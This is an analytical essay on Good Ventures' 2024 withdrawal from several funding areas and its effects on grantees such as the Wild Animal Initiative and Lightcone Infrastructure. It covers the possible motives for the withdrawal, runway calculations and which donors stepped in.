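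Moskovitz's comments leave out the possibility that staff may turn down more proposals than he would himself. Suppose a programme officer finds a policy group with an unusual founder and is confident, after several conversations, that the founder is harmless. Moskovitz might agree if the officer could put the case to him. If the officer can't, the safe choice is to drop the proposal, and Moskovitz never hears of it. Berger's warning of a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' bandwidth fits this, although it doesn't show that caution about reputation was the cause.

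The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, warned that the interview was one-sided, which nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also had a stake, since his organisation had lost its funding, and he had said in the 2024 thread that he considered the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures quite bad for the world. His account may still be accurate, but for these reasons his reading of Moskovitz's motives shouldn't count for more than Moskovitz's own.

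Readers of the podcast notes argued about whether "reputation" was a fair summary of Moskovitz's reasons. One pointed out that he had repeatedly rejected it as an oversimplification, and thought the details it left out would mostly have made him look better. Another replied that particular misreadings had frustrated Moskovitz, but that he had confirmed the broad outline. The first reader accepted that reputation had been part of the calculation, so the two disagreed less than it seemed. A third argued that Moskovitz's main objection to the rationality community was moral and that reputation was secondary, but admitted knowing little of the background.

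Habryka thought the constraints from Good Ventures were large, but he also believed, with much less confidence, that Open Philanthropy did harm on balance even after allowing for them. He said this to correct some listeners who took him to mean that Open Philanthropy would make good decisions if Good Ventures let it. His own experience suggests that Open Philanthropy's judgement mattered too. About 14 months before the June 2024 announcement, Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy to support a project to help new donors distribute grants. By Habryka's account, staff told him after six months of delays that they weren't interested in anything but LessWrong. He thought it was "not a crazy decision" for them to leave the work to Jaan Tallinn, who was already involved.

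Habryka also argued that the cuts would not protect anyone's reputation. He thought that funding strange but serious questions had attracted donors such as Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He expected that dropping those questions would make such donors less interested, and that giving in to reputational threats would invite more threats. He also doubted that donors have to defend every grant, since the public tolerates billionaires who buy yachts without explaining themselves. Moskovitz found the claim about other donors counterintuitive and suggested that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Even if Habryka's arguments showed that the policy was unwise, they would not establish the motive for it.

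### Testing four explanations

The statement and the comments contain four explanations: limited attention, low conviction, reputation and personal responsibility. Each predicts that Good Ventures would cut different areas, so comparing those predictions with the areas it cut is a way to test them. The test is rough because the list of areas comes largely from people who complained, and it may leave out uncontroversial areas that were cut without much discussion.

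If **limited attention** was the reason, Good Ventures would be expected to drop small areas that took a lot of its leaders' time for the money involved, and to avoid new ones. This fits the small size of the exits and the halt on new causes. Insect welfare was one of a growing number of small areas, and digital minds would have been a new one.

But a shortage of attention does not explain why these particular small areas were dropped. One commenter asked why digital minds would use up so much more bandwidth than technical AI safety, and thought the official explanation made no sense without more detail. Another was puzzled that Good Ventures could delegate so much of its grantmaking to Open Philanthropy but not these burdens. The most likely explanation is that Moskovitz distrusted the results. He felt responsible for what happened to the money, which is partly why attention was scarce.

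If **low conviction** were the reason, Good Ventures would cut the areas its owners found least persuasive and keep troublesome ones that they believed in. They kept the political work despite the anxiety, which fits. Insect welfare also fits, because Moskovitz said he had been thinking about the question for a long time and was still not convinced. Digital minds fits less well, because he accepted that such minds could matter morally and did not dispute that the research was worth doing. The rationality community fits badly. He was willing to stop supporting it even if the expected effects were good, so doubts about its value can't have been the whole reason.

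If Good Ventures were leaving areas to protect its **reputation**, we would expect it to leave those with the worst press first, and it didn't. A commenter who looked up critical coverage of effective altruism and Open Philanthropy found that nearly all of it was about work Good Ventures would continue to fund, especially AI risk, or about FTX and billionaire philanthropy in general. The areas it was leaving had received only a few passing remarks, mostly about digital sentience. Wytham Abbey was a possible exception, but the commenter did not know whether its sale was related.

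This was a quick search and not a proper count, but nobody in the discussion produced a good counterexample. The result rules out the simplest version of the reputation theory, because a funder that only wanted to avoid criticism would have left AI safety and national politics first.

Reputation could still have been one concern among several. Good Ventures might put up with bad press for work it considered essential but not for work it was unsure about, and a risk can influence a decision before any press coverage appears. One commenter had found that even well-educated friends thought it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds, and the commenter could easily imagine a hostile article about it. Habryka, however, would have been very surprised if the subject had done much harm to Good Ventures' reputation. When the commenter put the point about press coverage to Moskovitz,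 he agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but wrote, "I come from the 'less is less' school of PR." So he did expect some benefit to his reputation.

If the reason is **personal responsibility**, Good Ventures would leave areas where grantees might do things its owners objected to, whether or not anyone else noticed, but would be content for other people to fund those areas. The rationality community is the clearest case. Moskovitz thought funders who believed in its approach would make the community more coherent. Personal responsibility can also explain excluding whole organisations, because money for one project helps pay for offices, staff and events that the other projects share.

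Moskovitz's willingness to hand areas over to other funders helps to separate two possible motives for leaving: a sense of responsibility for the work and concern about the movement's brand. One commenter said that other funders would probably be less careful about publicity, so spreading the work among them could make the whole movement look worse. If Moskovitz had cared mainly about the brand, he would have had a reason to keep control. He replied that spreading the work reduced some of the risks some of the time. He also said elsewhere that having a second large foundation had not protected him before, since outsiders blamed him for Bankman-Fried's ideas anyway. Leaving an area may do little to stop such blame, but he no longer pays for the work.

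A clearer test would be whether he would have funded the same work in secret, since secrecy would remove a worry about reputation but not one about responsibility. His writing about paying for a platform suggests that he would have refused, at least for the rationality community. There is no similar evidence for work on animals or digital minds.

### The two hard cases

Insect welfare is an unusual cause, but few people oppose it. One reader, who had assumed the public took little interest in shrimp or wild animals, asked to see the hostile articles. The reply was that these areas had not run into such trouble, but that people saw them as risks. Moskovitz did not object to anything the insect groups had done. He had doubts about the field itself, and it still took some of his energy. Low conviction and limited attention explain most of this case, and the other two reasons add little.

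Digital minds is a harder case because Moskovitz thought the question mattered. He said he was staying out because AI safety demanded his time and because getting involved risked confusing the public about what AI safety is for. Neither his comments nor later events show which reason was more important. Berger announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds, but didn't say why. Its leaders might have found more time, or the subject might have come to seem less strange. The change does make it unlikely that Good Ventures had a fixed moral objection to the field. Berger did not name insect welfare among the areas that were reopening.

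### Whether better results could win the money back

If the problem is **attention**, better results will not help much by themselves, because the funder already accepts that the work is good. Making the grant easier to support might help. A small research group could join a larger organisation that the funder already knows, or another donor could take the lead and answer the questions that would otherwise reach Tuna and Moskovitz. The funder may also have more time later for reasons unrelated to the grantee, so it is worth asking again after a year or so.

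If the funder is leaving because it lacks **conviction**, evidence about the area could bring the money back. Suppose a group that works on farmed insects doubles the number of animals it helps per dollar. That would impress a donor who already cares about insects, but it would do little to persuade one who doubts that insects can suffer or who thinks the same money would achieve more for chickens. Moskovitz said he could be convinced but didn't say what would convince him. A grantee should find out which doubt it is facing before spending its last year of funding on a better impact report.

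**Reputation** can work against a successful grantee because success brings attention. If Habryka is right about how staff choose grants, the grantee also has to look safe to a programme officer who may not get a chance to explain a complicated case. Describing the work clearly in public would help, and moving the contentious part into a separate organisation might help too. Moskovitz's experience with Boudin suggests that the new organisation would need separate money as well as a separate name.

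Results matter least if the funder's concern is **personal responsibility**. Moskovitz was prepared to give up good outcomes to avoid answering for work he did not want to support, so proof of more good outcomes would not address his concern. The grantee would have to change whom it works with or what it gives a platform to. For an organisation that exists to host open argument, that might mean giving up the work it wanted the money for, in which case it would do better to look for another donor.

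## Measuring the effect on organisations that depend on one funder

How urgently a grantee needs another donor depends on the share of its budget it is losing, when its last grant runs out, how much of the money other donors have replaced, and what work it has cut. The share alone is a poor guide. A group that loses a quarter of its funding may have to dismiss people within weeks, while one that loses 80% may carry on much as before if its grant has two years left and another donor then takes over.

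### Working out the runway

The share is the departing funder's annual payments divided by the grantee's annual spending. Large grants often cover several years, so the payments have to be spread over the whole period. If a group records a three-year grant of $6 million in the year it arrives, its income will appear to collapse the next year, even though the grant still has two years to run. Spending is also a safer base than income, because a group that has been living partly on its savings has a shortfall that the exit did not cause.

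The runway takes a little more work. Take the research institute from the earlier example, which gets $60,000 of its $100,000 a month from a funder that is leaving. Suppose that other donors supply the rest, that the last grant has 12 months to run, and that the institute has $300,000 in savings. Once the grant ends, those savings cover the shortfall for five months. If the budget balances until the grant ends, the general formula is:

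*runway = months left on the last grant + (savings ÷ monthly shortfall afterwards)*

For the institute, that gives 17 months.

The formula also shows why a grantee might cut its spending while it still has plenty of money. Suppose the institute can save $20,000 a month by leaving two posts empty. If it waits until the grant ends, the monthly shortfall drops to $40,000 and the runway grows to 19.5 months. If it leaves the posts empty from the start, it also saves $240,000 during the last year of the grant, and the runway grows to 25.5 months. The drawback is that the institute does less for a year than it could afford to, which will prove unnecessary if a new donor turns up in the tenth month.

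A funder that fails does much more damage than one that chooses to leave, even if the monthly loss is the same. If the institute's funder went bankrupt, its payments stopped at once and its creditors recovered $200,000 of past grants, the institute would have $100,000 in savings to cover a shortfall of $60,000 a month. It would run out of money in less than two months instead of 17.

A pledge from a new donor is less certain than a payment, and a single grant does not replace a funder that had renewed its support for years. Cuts are even harder to measure, because the result depends on whether a group's current work is compared with what it did last year or with what it had planned to do. Staff may also accept lower pay while the work continues, a loss that a list of cancelled projects would miss.

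### The Wild Animal Initiative

The Wild Animal Initiative gives grants to scientists who study wild animal welfare, does its own research, and runs events to bring more researchers into the field. After the June 2024 announcement, it told donors that Open Philanthropy had been giving it about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget.

The $2 million was about 0.35% of the $575 million that Good Ventures spent on Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023. If fourteen organisations of this size had each lost half their budget, the exits would still have totalled less than 5% of that spending.

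Besides the exit, the group faced a fall in donations from its other donors, from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023. It thought it could fix the causes of that fall, so it drew on its reserves and added a few staff instead of cutting back. If those donors gave the same amount again in 2024, about $700,000 of a $4 million budget was already coming out of savings. Without Open Philanthropy, the yearly gap would be $2.7 million, and Good Ventures' decision would account for about three quarters of it. This calculation is possible because the appeal described the two causes of the gap separately.

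Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay the rest of a $6 million grant that covered July 2023 to June 2026, and that it would make no more grants. It had committed the money a year before the announcement, so this was not an exit grant in the strict sense. The grantee had two years of notice largely by luck, because one whose three-year grant had started in July 2021 would have had almost none.

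Even with two years of reserves, the group considered it reckless to change nothing until they ran out, for the reason the institute's figures illustrate. It waited until early 2025 to decide what to cut, so that it could first see how much it raised. It also decided to base its budget on the number of donors as well as the total raised, since one new donor giving $2 million a year would leave it as exposed as before. It set a target of $240,000 from people giving $10,000 or less.

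Later in 2024 the Navigation Fund made a non-binding pledge of about $1 million for the second half of 2026, which would match Open Philanthropy's payments for six months. The Wild Animal Initiative counted the pledge as three months of extra runway because it divided the money by its whole budget of about $4 million a year. If it cut that budget by 40%, the money would last five months. All three figures are correct, so anyone comparing two grantees has to check that both calculated their runway in the same way.

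Most of the cuts fell on people outside the organisation. For 2025, the Wild Animal Initiative planned to give outside researchers $670,000 instead of $2,000,000. It could reduce these grants quickly and keep its own staff. Saving the same $1.33 million on staff would have meant losing roughly 10 to 16 people, based on its estimate that each costs $83,000 to $140,000 a year with travel and training. Instead, the field lost the equivalent of about seven to thirteen large research grants, which would have gone to scientists who may never have dealt with Good Ventures.

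The size of the cut depends on the starting point. The group had been giving researchers between $1 million and $2 million a year, so the fall from its actual spending was between a third and two thirds. It planned to spend $3.78 million in total in 2025, only slightly less than the $4 million or so it had been spending, which suggests either that other costs had risen or that the $2,000,000 had been a plan for growth.

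The Wild Animal Initiative ended up better funded than it had feared. In late 2024 it still had to raise $2.68 million by the end of the year, and it had raised only $434,860 over the same period of 2023. Raising the same amount again would have left it $2.24 million short and forced it onto what it called a survival budget. A year later, it gave its 2025 budget as $3,772,000, almost exactly the original target. It wanted $4.1 million for 2026 and was only $267,000 short. The 2026 budget included two new posts, one to look after its network of researchers and one to raise money from foundations. It had also received its first grants from foundations outside the effective altruism community.

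The grants to scientists also continued. Kerr reported that a later call for proposals drew 401 expressions of interest, among the highest numbers since the programme began in 2021. The group invited 53 applicants to submit full proposals.

The organisation's budget had therefore recovered to about its old size before Open Philanthropy's last grant ran out in June 2026, but it still relied on large donors. It had once calculated that it could balance its books without dismissing anyone if its revenue grew by 12% a year for five years and it made far fewer grants. Starting from $1.3 million in 2023, that growth would bring revenue to about $2.3 million a year, little more than half of its 2026 target. The Navigation Fund's pledge ran only to December 2026, so 2027 is the first year in which the organisation can count on neither funder.

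### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organisation, runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a public site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. In November 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank and appealed for $3 million to get through the next 12 months.

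Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that two thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funders had dropped out. Another sixth of the money would pay for work Lightcone had already done, which left one sixth. The appeal combined the effects of three separate events, two of which happened before June 2024, so most of the shortfall cannot simply be attributed to the Good Ventures decision.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund came first, in November 2022. The fund had supported Lightcone's work and encouraged it to expand aggressively. FTX's bankruptcy estate then sued to get the money back. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent a further 15% of the original sum on lawyers. Habryka said that the defence took up most of his energy for a year.

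The uncertainty was a problem long before the settlement. In mid-2023, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, and explained that the range was wide mostly because of uncertainty about FTX. FTX's creditors might ask Lightcone for nothing or for as much as $4 million. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million but did not know what it owed legally. An organisation can't calculate its runway if it doesn't know how much of its savings it can keep. The Wild Animal Initiative didn't have this problem, because Good Ventures did not ask for any money back.

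FTX's failure also reduced what Lightcone could get from a donor who still wanted to support it. Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid the settlement as an advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of what the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. Habryka's "another sixth" refers to this arrangement.

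**Open Philanthropy's partial exit** followed in October 2023, the award date in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Good Ventures' record of the grant. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. The date and the split fit Habryka's recollection that staff were interested only in LessWrong. The exit grant came eight months before Good Ventures announced its own exits, so it shouldn't count as one of their effects. The $370,000 doesn't measure Lightcone's loss either, because it is the size of the exit grant, not of the support that was ending.

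Good Ventures' exclusion of Lightcone in 2024 ended the chance of another grant for LessWrong. The last grant was worth about $1.3 million a year, which is a reasonable estimate of the loss only if Open Philanthropy would have renewed it at the same level. A grantmaker there who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone later wrote that the exit came before the team had decided whether to continue funding, or how much to give.

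Habryka's fractions treat the three main funders as equally important. Lightcone's own chart of its donations shows that Open Philanthropy gave over $8 million, far more than the others, as Pollock notes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*. Losing Open Philanthropy therefore mattered more than "one third" suggests, and losing FTX's future grants mattered less, although FTX also cost Lightcone money it had already spent.

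The exclusion cannot explain the fall in Lightcone's spending reported in the appeal, from $8 million a year to $3 million, which Habryka dated to 2023. During 2022 and the first months of 2023, Lightcone had also run shared offices for people working on AI safety. In the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a reader estimated that these offices cost about $3 million to run in 2022, so closing them could account for more than half of the fall.

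The $3 million that Lightcone asked for was also larger than its usual yearly need. Habryka gave this breakdown in the comments:

| Item | Amount for the year |
|---|---|
| Pay for six core staff | $1.4 million |
| Running and maintaining Lighthaven | $1.6 million |
| Interest on the Lighthaven loan | $1 million |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Website hosting and subscriptions | $120,000 |
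| Expected income from Lighthaven | −$2.55 million |
| **Ordinary shortfall** | **$1.9 million** |
| Interest postponed from November 2024 | $1 million |
| **Total to raise** | **$2.9 million** |

About a third of Lightcone's $3 million appeal was for an interest payment that it had put off until March 2025. The lost LessWrong grant of $1.3 million a year would have covered about two thirds of the ordinary shortfall. The Good Ventures exclusion was therefore a major cause of Lightcone's difficulties in 2025, but it accounts for less than half of the appeal.

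Excluding interest, Lightcone was losing about $75,000 a month, so $200,000 would have lasted less than three months. It would then have faced a $1 million bill that it could not pay. It owned a building worth about $1 million next to Lighthaven, but had found it hard to borrow against.

Individual donors had already replaced some of the missing money. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. By the time the 2024 appeal closed on 19 January 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised over $2.1 million and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. This was well short of $3 million but just above $2 million. Habryka thought Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very extensive cuts if it had raised less than $2 million.

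The staff bore part of the loss. When a reader asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries, Habryka replied that average pay had already been about half its normal level for six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and had donated about $300,000 at the end of 2023. He did not think the low pay could continue, because his colleagues could earn about three times as much elsewhere. Measuring the damage by LessWrong's traffic or the number of events at Lighthaven would have missed this loss.

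Lightcone survived 2025. It later reported that its donations for the year had roughly matched its needs of $3.1 million, including the overdue interest, and that Lighthaven was close to covering its own costs. It wanted about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down if it could not raise about $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) raised at least $1,457,155 on one donation platform, slightly more than that minimum. Lightcone is much smaller than it was in 2022. It has replaced two-year grants with a fundraiser every winter, and it could close if one fails.

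### Rethink Priorities and the New York University programme

Rethink Priorities worked on several of the excluded subjects, and the effects differed between them. In Tremlett's thread, Kieran Greig reported that the Navigation Fund had promised to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but that the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had found some money for research on digital sentience but no long-term commitments. Greig described the losses by subject and gave no total, so it is unclear what share of its budget Rethink Priorities lost.

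The invertebrate work survived. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on it through the end of 2026, compared with a core budget of $7.5 million for the whole organisation. Donors had given all of that money specifically for invertebrates, and Rethink Priorities did not plan to add any general funds. The work could therefore end if a few donors changed their minds, even if the organisation was doing well. Rethink Priorities' research on digital minds was growing. In 2025 it developed a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and it planned a larger programme for 2026.

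Rethink Priorities also provides some evidence on whether Good Ventures applied a category exclusion. In late 2025 Open Philanthropy was still offering to match donations to Rethink Priorities' global health team, up to a total of $400,000. This shows that Rethink Priorities was not excluded from every grant Open Philanthropy could arrange. But the matching money may have come from another donor, so Good Ventures may still have had such a rule.

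New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program had less time than the Wild Animal Initiative before its Open Philanthropy money ran out in August 2025, fourteen months after the announcement. The Navigation Fund then gave it bridge funding of about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. That kept the programme going until around the beginning of 2027 but did not pay for the growth it had planned. The Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to increase its support for the programme, so even at its existing size, the programme was smaller than it might have been.

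The Shrimp Welfare Project lost a larger share of its funding than any other grantee that published a figure, but it was fairly secure for a time because the Navigation Fund planned to cover the year after its grant ended. Leaf, the programme for teenagers, was in a worse position. In November 2024, Jamie Harris said that it was short of money partly because of Open Philanthropy's policy on minors, and he knew of no funder that had replaced Open Philanthropy.

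### Who is missing from the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from organisations that were asking for donations, which gave them a reason to make their position sound urgent. The Wild Animal Initiative was open about this. When a reader was delighted by the Navigation Fund's pledge, the organisation's representative explained that the post was deliberately dry because people might take good news to mean that everything was now fine.

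Even so, the group published the pledge promptly, although this could only weaken its fundraising appeal. Funders' records can also confirm some of the dates and amounts, as they do for Lightcone's 2023 grant. A grantee's claims about what would have happened without the exit, or what will happen if its appeal fails, are much harder to check. The Wild Animal Initiative faced a real risk of having to adopt a survival budget, and Lightcone of having to close, but neither happened.

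Outside assessments help a little. *Wild Animal Initiative*, a review by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, found no concerns about the group's organisational health serious enough to affect its recommendation. But Animal Charity Evaluators was also one of the group's largest funders, so it had an interest in the group.

A bigger problem is that nobody has published a full list of the affected grantees, and only a few of them answered Tremlett's request for information. According to the Wild Animal Initiative, the Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the groups it was rescuing because at least one thought being listed would hurt its reputation. The organisations with good figures are therefore the ones that were comfortable discussing their finances in public and had supporters to appeal to, and they probably did better than average. None of them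 closed in the period their accounts cover, but a small group that did close would have had little reason to post about it.

Individual researchers are even harder to trace. Supporters set up the Arthropoda Foundation to coordinate money for the insect scientists who had lost funding. Some of these scientists may since have moved to other subjects, but no charity's accounts would show the change.

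Other losses were projects that nobody had started. Before the exit, the Wild Animal Initiative thought Open Philanthropy might help launch new work on wild animals, such as a field trial of contraceptives for city rats or a research consortium of several universities. Open Philanthropy had not promised to fund these projects, so they don't count as lost grants, and no grantee could report losing the money.

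## Deciding whether to fill the gap as another donor

Other donors can easily find grantees that publish appeals for funding, but projects that never started are harder to find. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff were best able to name such projects because they knew which grants they had been preparing to recommend.

### What a donor could find out in 2024

A donor thinking of stepping in needs to know which grants the departing funder would otherwise have made and how large they would have been. The donor also needs to know how long each group's money will last, since a group with two months of funding left can't wait as long as one with two years. Another donor may already have promised to fill the gap. The first funder's reasons for leaving may also apply to the new donor.

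| What the donor needs to know | What was public in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Which grants the funder would have made | No list, only the subject areas that readers pieced together |
| How large they would have been | A ceiling of 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking, and its past grants |
| When each grantee's money runs out | Dates from the few grantees that appealed for donations |
| Who else is stepping in | The Navigation Fund's plans, as grantees described them |
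| What the work costs a funder besides money | Moskovitz's comments, mostly in general terms |

Berger invited anyone who might fund digital minds work to contact Open Philanthropy directly, and he offered advice to philanthropists with more than $1 million a year to put into new areas. He also said that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with any new funder who wanted a partner in the excluded areas, and that staff would spend the coming months looking for such funders. The commenter he was answering replied that former grantees had given a different account of how much staff could help them find money.

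The invitation was of little use to people with less to give. In the thread under the Good Ventures announcement, one donor asked staff to name the grants they would have recommended without the policy change, because that donor and others might want to fund them. Nobody answered in the thread. Such a list would have been more useful than a list of areas, because staff had already done some of the work of choosing between projects. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons not to publish it, since some applicants would not want people to know they had lost a grant, but staff could have asked the applicants for permission.

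Donors could rebuild part of the list themselves. When a reader asked the Wild Animal Initiative which groups the Navigation Fund was rescuing, its representative suggested listing the groups that had received recurring grants from Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme and still had a grant in 2023, then removing those that worked on farmed vertebrates. This finds established animal groups but not first-time applicants, and it doesn't help find AI groups.

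One commenter also wished that the funders had explained the hazards of each area. Some of the problems Moskovitz described would not affect a new donor. He found insect welfare draining partly because he wasn't convinced by it, and a donor who cares about insects would not have that problem. Other problems would remain whoever funds the work, such as any public confusion about AI safety caused by research on digital minds.

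### Whether money in an excluded area is worth more

The same commenter argued that anyone who believed in the abandoned work could now achieve more with each dollar. Berger made the point more mildly, saying he expected the opportunities left for other funders to look stronger. A large funder normally pays for the best projects in a field first, and smaller donors have to choose from what remains, so the best projects become available to them when the large funder leaves.

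A large funder's exit can greatly increase how much good another donor can do in a field. Suppose a field has five projects that cost $100,000 each and would produce 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of benefit. While a large funder pays for the best four, a donor with $100,000 can add only the fifth project, worth 2 units, and would do better in another field where the same money produces 5. If the large funder leaves and nobody else reacts, the donor can pay for the best project and add 10 units, five times as much as before.

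But suppose a second donor has already taken over the best two projects. The best one left is worth 6 units, which still beats the other field. Suppose there is also a one-in-three chance that the large funder will return in time to pay for its old projects. If it does return, the donor's gift to the third project frees the large funder's money for the fifth, so the gift adds only 2 units. The expected benefit is two thirds of 6 plus one third of 2, or about 4.7 units. That is more than double what the donor could have achieved in the field before the exit, but less than the donor could achieve in the other field.

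How much a donor achieves by filling the gap depends on how quickly other donors react. After the 2024 exits, the Navigation Fund took over the funding of groups that already had recurring grants from Open Philanthropy, which left newer groups and projects still looking for money. The Navigation Fund had chosen its grantees by their funding history, so the newer ones were not necessarily worse, and a donor willing to investigate them might have found work as good as what the fund rescued.

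Donors who don't talk to each other can also promise money to the same project. The simplest precaution is to ask applicants what they will do if they are turned down. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for work on digital minds asked this of applicants for all three kinds of funding it offered. For its career fellowships, Longview also gave priority to people who could not easily do the work without its money, or whose existing funding came with restrictions.

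The original funder can return sooner than other donors expect. Good Ventures reopened digital minds as a funding area in October 2025, less than 16 months after Berger had said it would not fund the field. A donor who had paid for a one-year project in the meantime lost nothing, but one who had built a grantmaking team on the assumption that Good Ventures would stay away might have planned differently had they known it would return.

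The gift can do harm if the funder applies a category exclusion. Suppose a new donor gives an AI policy institute $100,000 to start work on an excluded subject, and the institute then loses the funder's $1 million grant for everything else. Habryka had heard of organisations that feared something like this. The donor should ask the institute to check with its main funder first, or should pay for the work at a separate organisation.

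The commenter who thought that money in these areas had become more valuable did not recommend moving all of one's giving there. To them, it seemed a little uncooperative to leave Good Ventures to fund all of the work that everyone considered excellent just because it was still willing to.

### Who stepped in, and why

The Navigation Fund is the clearest example of a donor filling the gap. According to the Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024), the fund made a non-binding commitment to sustain funding until the end of 2026 for all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer support. This was a response to the exit, because Good Ventures' decision determined which grantees were eligible.

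The commitment did not cover the charity Animal Ethics or Rethink Priorities' work on wild animals, because Open Philanthropy had not been funding them for that subject. It also did not make up for the growth that grantees had hoped for. The Wild Animal Initiative expected no further grants for wild animals from the Navigation Fund before 2027. It knew of no other funder that had some interest in its approach and could give at least $3 million a year, so the field had largely moved from depending on one foundation to depending on another.

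The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue through 2027, and to decide again in later years. The Wild Animal Initiative thought renewal was more likely than not for 2027, but less likely than not for 2028. The fund had launched only in 2023 and had not prioritized wild animals before the exit, so its plans could easily change. Its announcement of money for AI safety has vanished, which is another reason for grantees to be careful. The Wild Animal Initiative warned in its appeal for 2026 that other large funders were shifting their priorities too.

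The Arthropoda Foundation was very probably a response to Good Ventures' exit from insect welfare, although not to the public announcement. Its *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science* went up on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, twelve minutes after Berger's post, which was too soon for the foundation to have been set up in response. But Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees, and the three founders were close to them. Daniela Waldhorn ran animal welfare research at Rethink Priorities, and Abraham Rowe had co-founded the Wild Animal Initiative. The founders wrote that funding for insect studies was "now uncertain" without naming Good Ventures. The third founder, Bob Fischer, later described the funding that insect scientists had lost.

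The founders thought they could usefully give away only about $100,000 a year at first, and two or three times that as the field grew. They wanted to give scientists some certainty about funding over several years, because a professor has to commit now to a student who will start next year and finish two years later. They also expected to make donations go further by reimbursing many research costs directly, which avoids the overhead that universities charge.

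The Animal Welfare Fund, another pooled fund, helped cover a cost that donors to particular projects often leave out. Its *July to December 2025* grant report lists $214,678 for Rethink Priorities to pay someone to lead its work on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals, and to fund urgent opportunities. The fund's managers explained that Rethink Priorities lacked the unrestricted funding for this. The grant filled part of the gap, but the explanation concerned Rethink Priorities' finances in 2025 and doesn't show that the managers were reacting to the exit.

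Digital minds work is the weakest example of replacement, because Good Ventures had not been funding the field. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, launched a Digital Sentience Consortium with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. They offered fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. The announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff and Longview Philanthropy, 2025), gave three reasons unrelated to Good Ventures: scientists had begun to take the possibility of AI sentience seriously, there was now practical research to pay for, and only a few dozen people worked on these questions full time. Good Ventures' absence may have made the field look more neglected, but the consortium might well have started anyway.

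Longview then put a figure on the gap, which Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had not done in 2024. In a notice reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, Longview told donors that the consortium's first round had left about $2.5 million of vetted projects unfunded. Longview ran another round in July 2026, with typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff and Longview Philanthropy, 2026) reports that the organisers put more weight on how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status.

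The Navigation Fund transferred its work in this field to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also founded, according to a note on the page for Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The handover did not necessarily reduce the money available, but applicants who had built a relationship with the Navigation Fund would have had to start again with different people.

### Working through Open Philanthropy or around it

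A donor who wants to fund an excluded area needs someone to find and vet the grants. Berger wanted donors to use Open Philanthropy, whose staff already knew many of the grantees. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was running pooled funds, accepting money for particular programmes, and advising donors on individual grants or the choice of causes. It typically advised people who wanted recommendations for giving at least $1 million a year.

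Habryka thought it would be unwise for Open Philanthropy to accept a large new donor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which donor had paid for which grant, so a controversial grant would still reflect on Moskovitz. Staff would know this and keep Moskovitz's preferences in mind even when advising someone else. Habryka's best guess was that if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, some staff should leave and set up a separate institution, while continuing to share ideas with Open Philanthropy.

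Moskovitz hoped new donors would solve the problem from within Open Philanthropy. He said his apparent power came from the lack of other funding, not from formal control, and he offered to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. He wanted Open Philanthropy to stop being synonymous with Good Ventures and thought donors could divide the focus areas between them. But he accepted that this would fail if staff behaved as though it weren't true, and he didn't object to having several separate organisations. Habryka was somewhat relieved by this reply but still doubted that other donors could trust Open Philanthropy enough. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic, because many think tanks have started with one funder and later built their own reputations, though this takes time.

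Both men had a point, and the best route depends on the area. Tuna and Moskovitz paid Open Philanthropy's running costs, so a donor who used it to fund an excluded area would rely on staff whose salaries were paid by the people who had just left that area. This makes Habryka's worry reasonable even if nobody applies pressure.

On the other hand, Good Ventures has no grants to cut in an area it has left, so a donor there avoids a common problem with joint giving. If a donor gives $1 million to work that Good Ventures also supports, Good Ventures can give $1 million less, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever Good Ventures funds instead. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2025 that it had no clear principles for handling this risk, beyond being open with donors about the risks and safeguards in each case.

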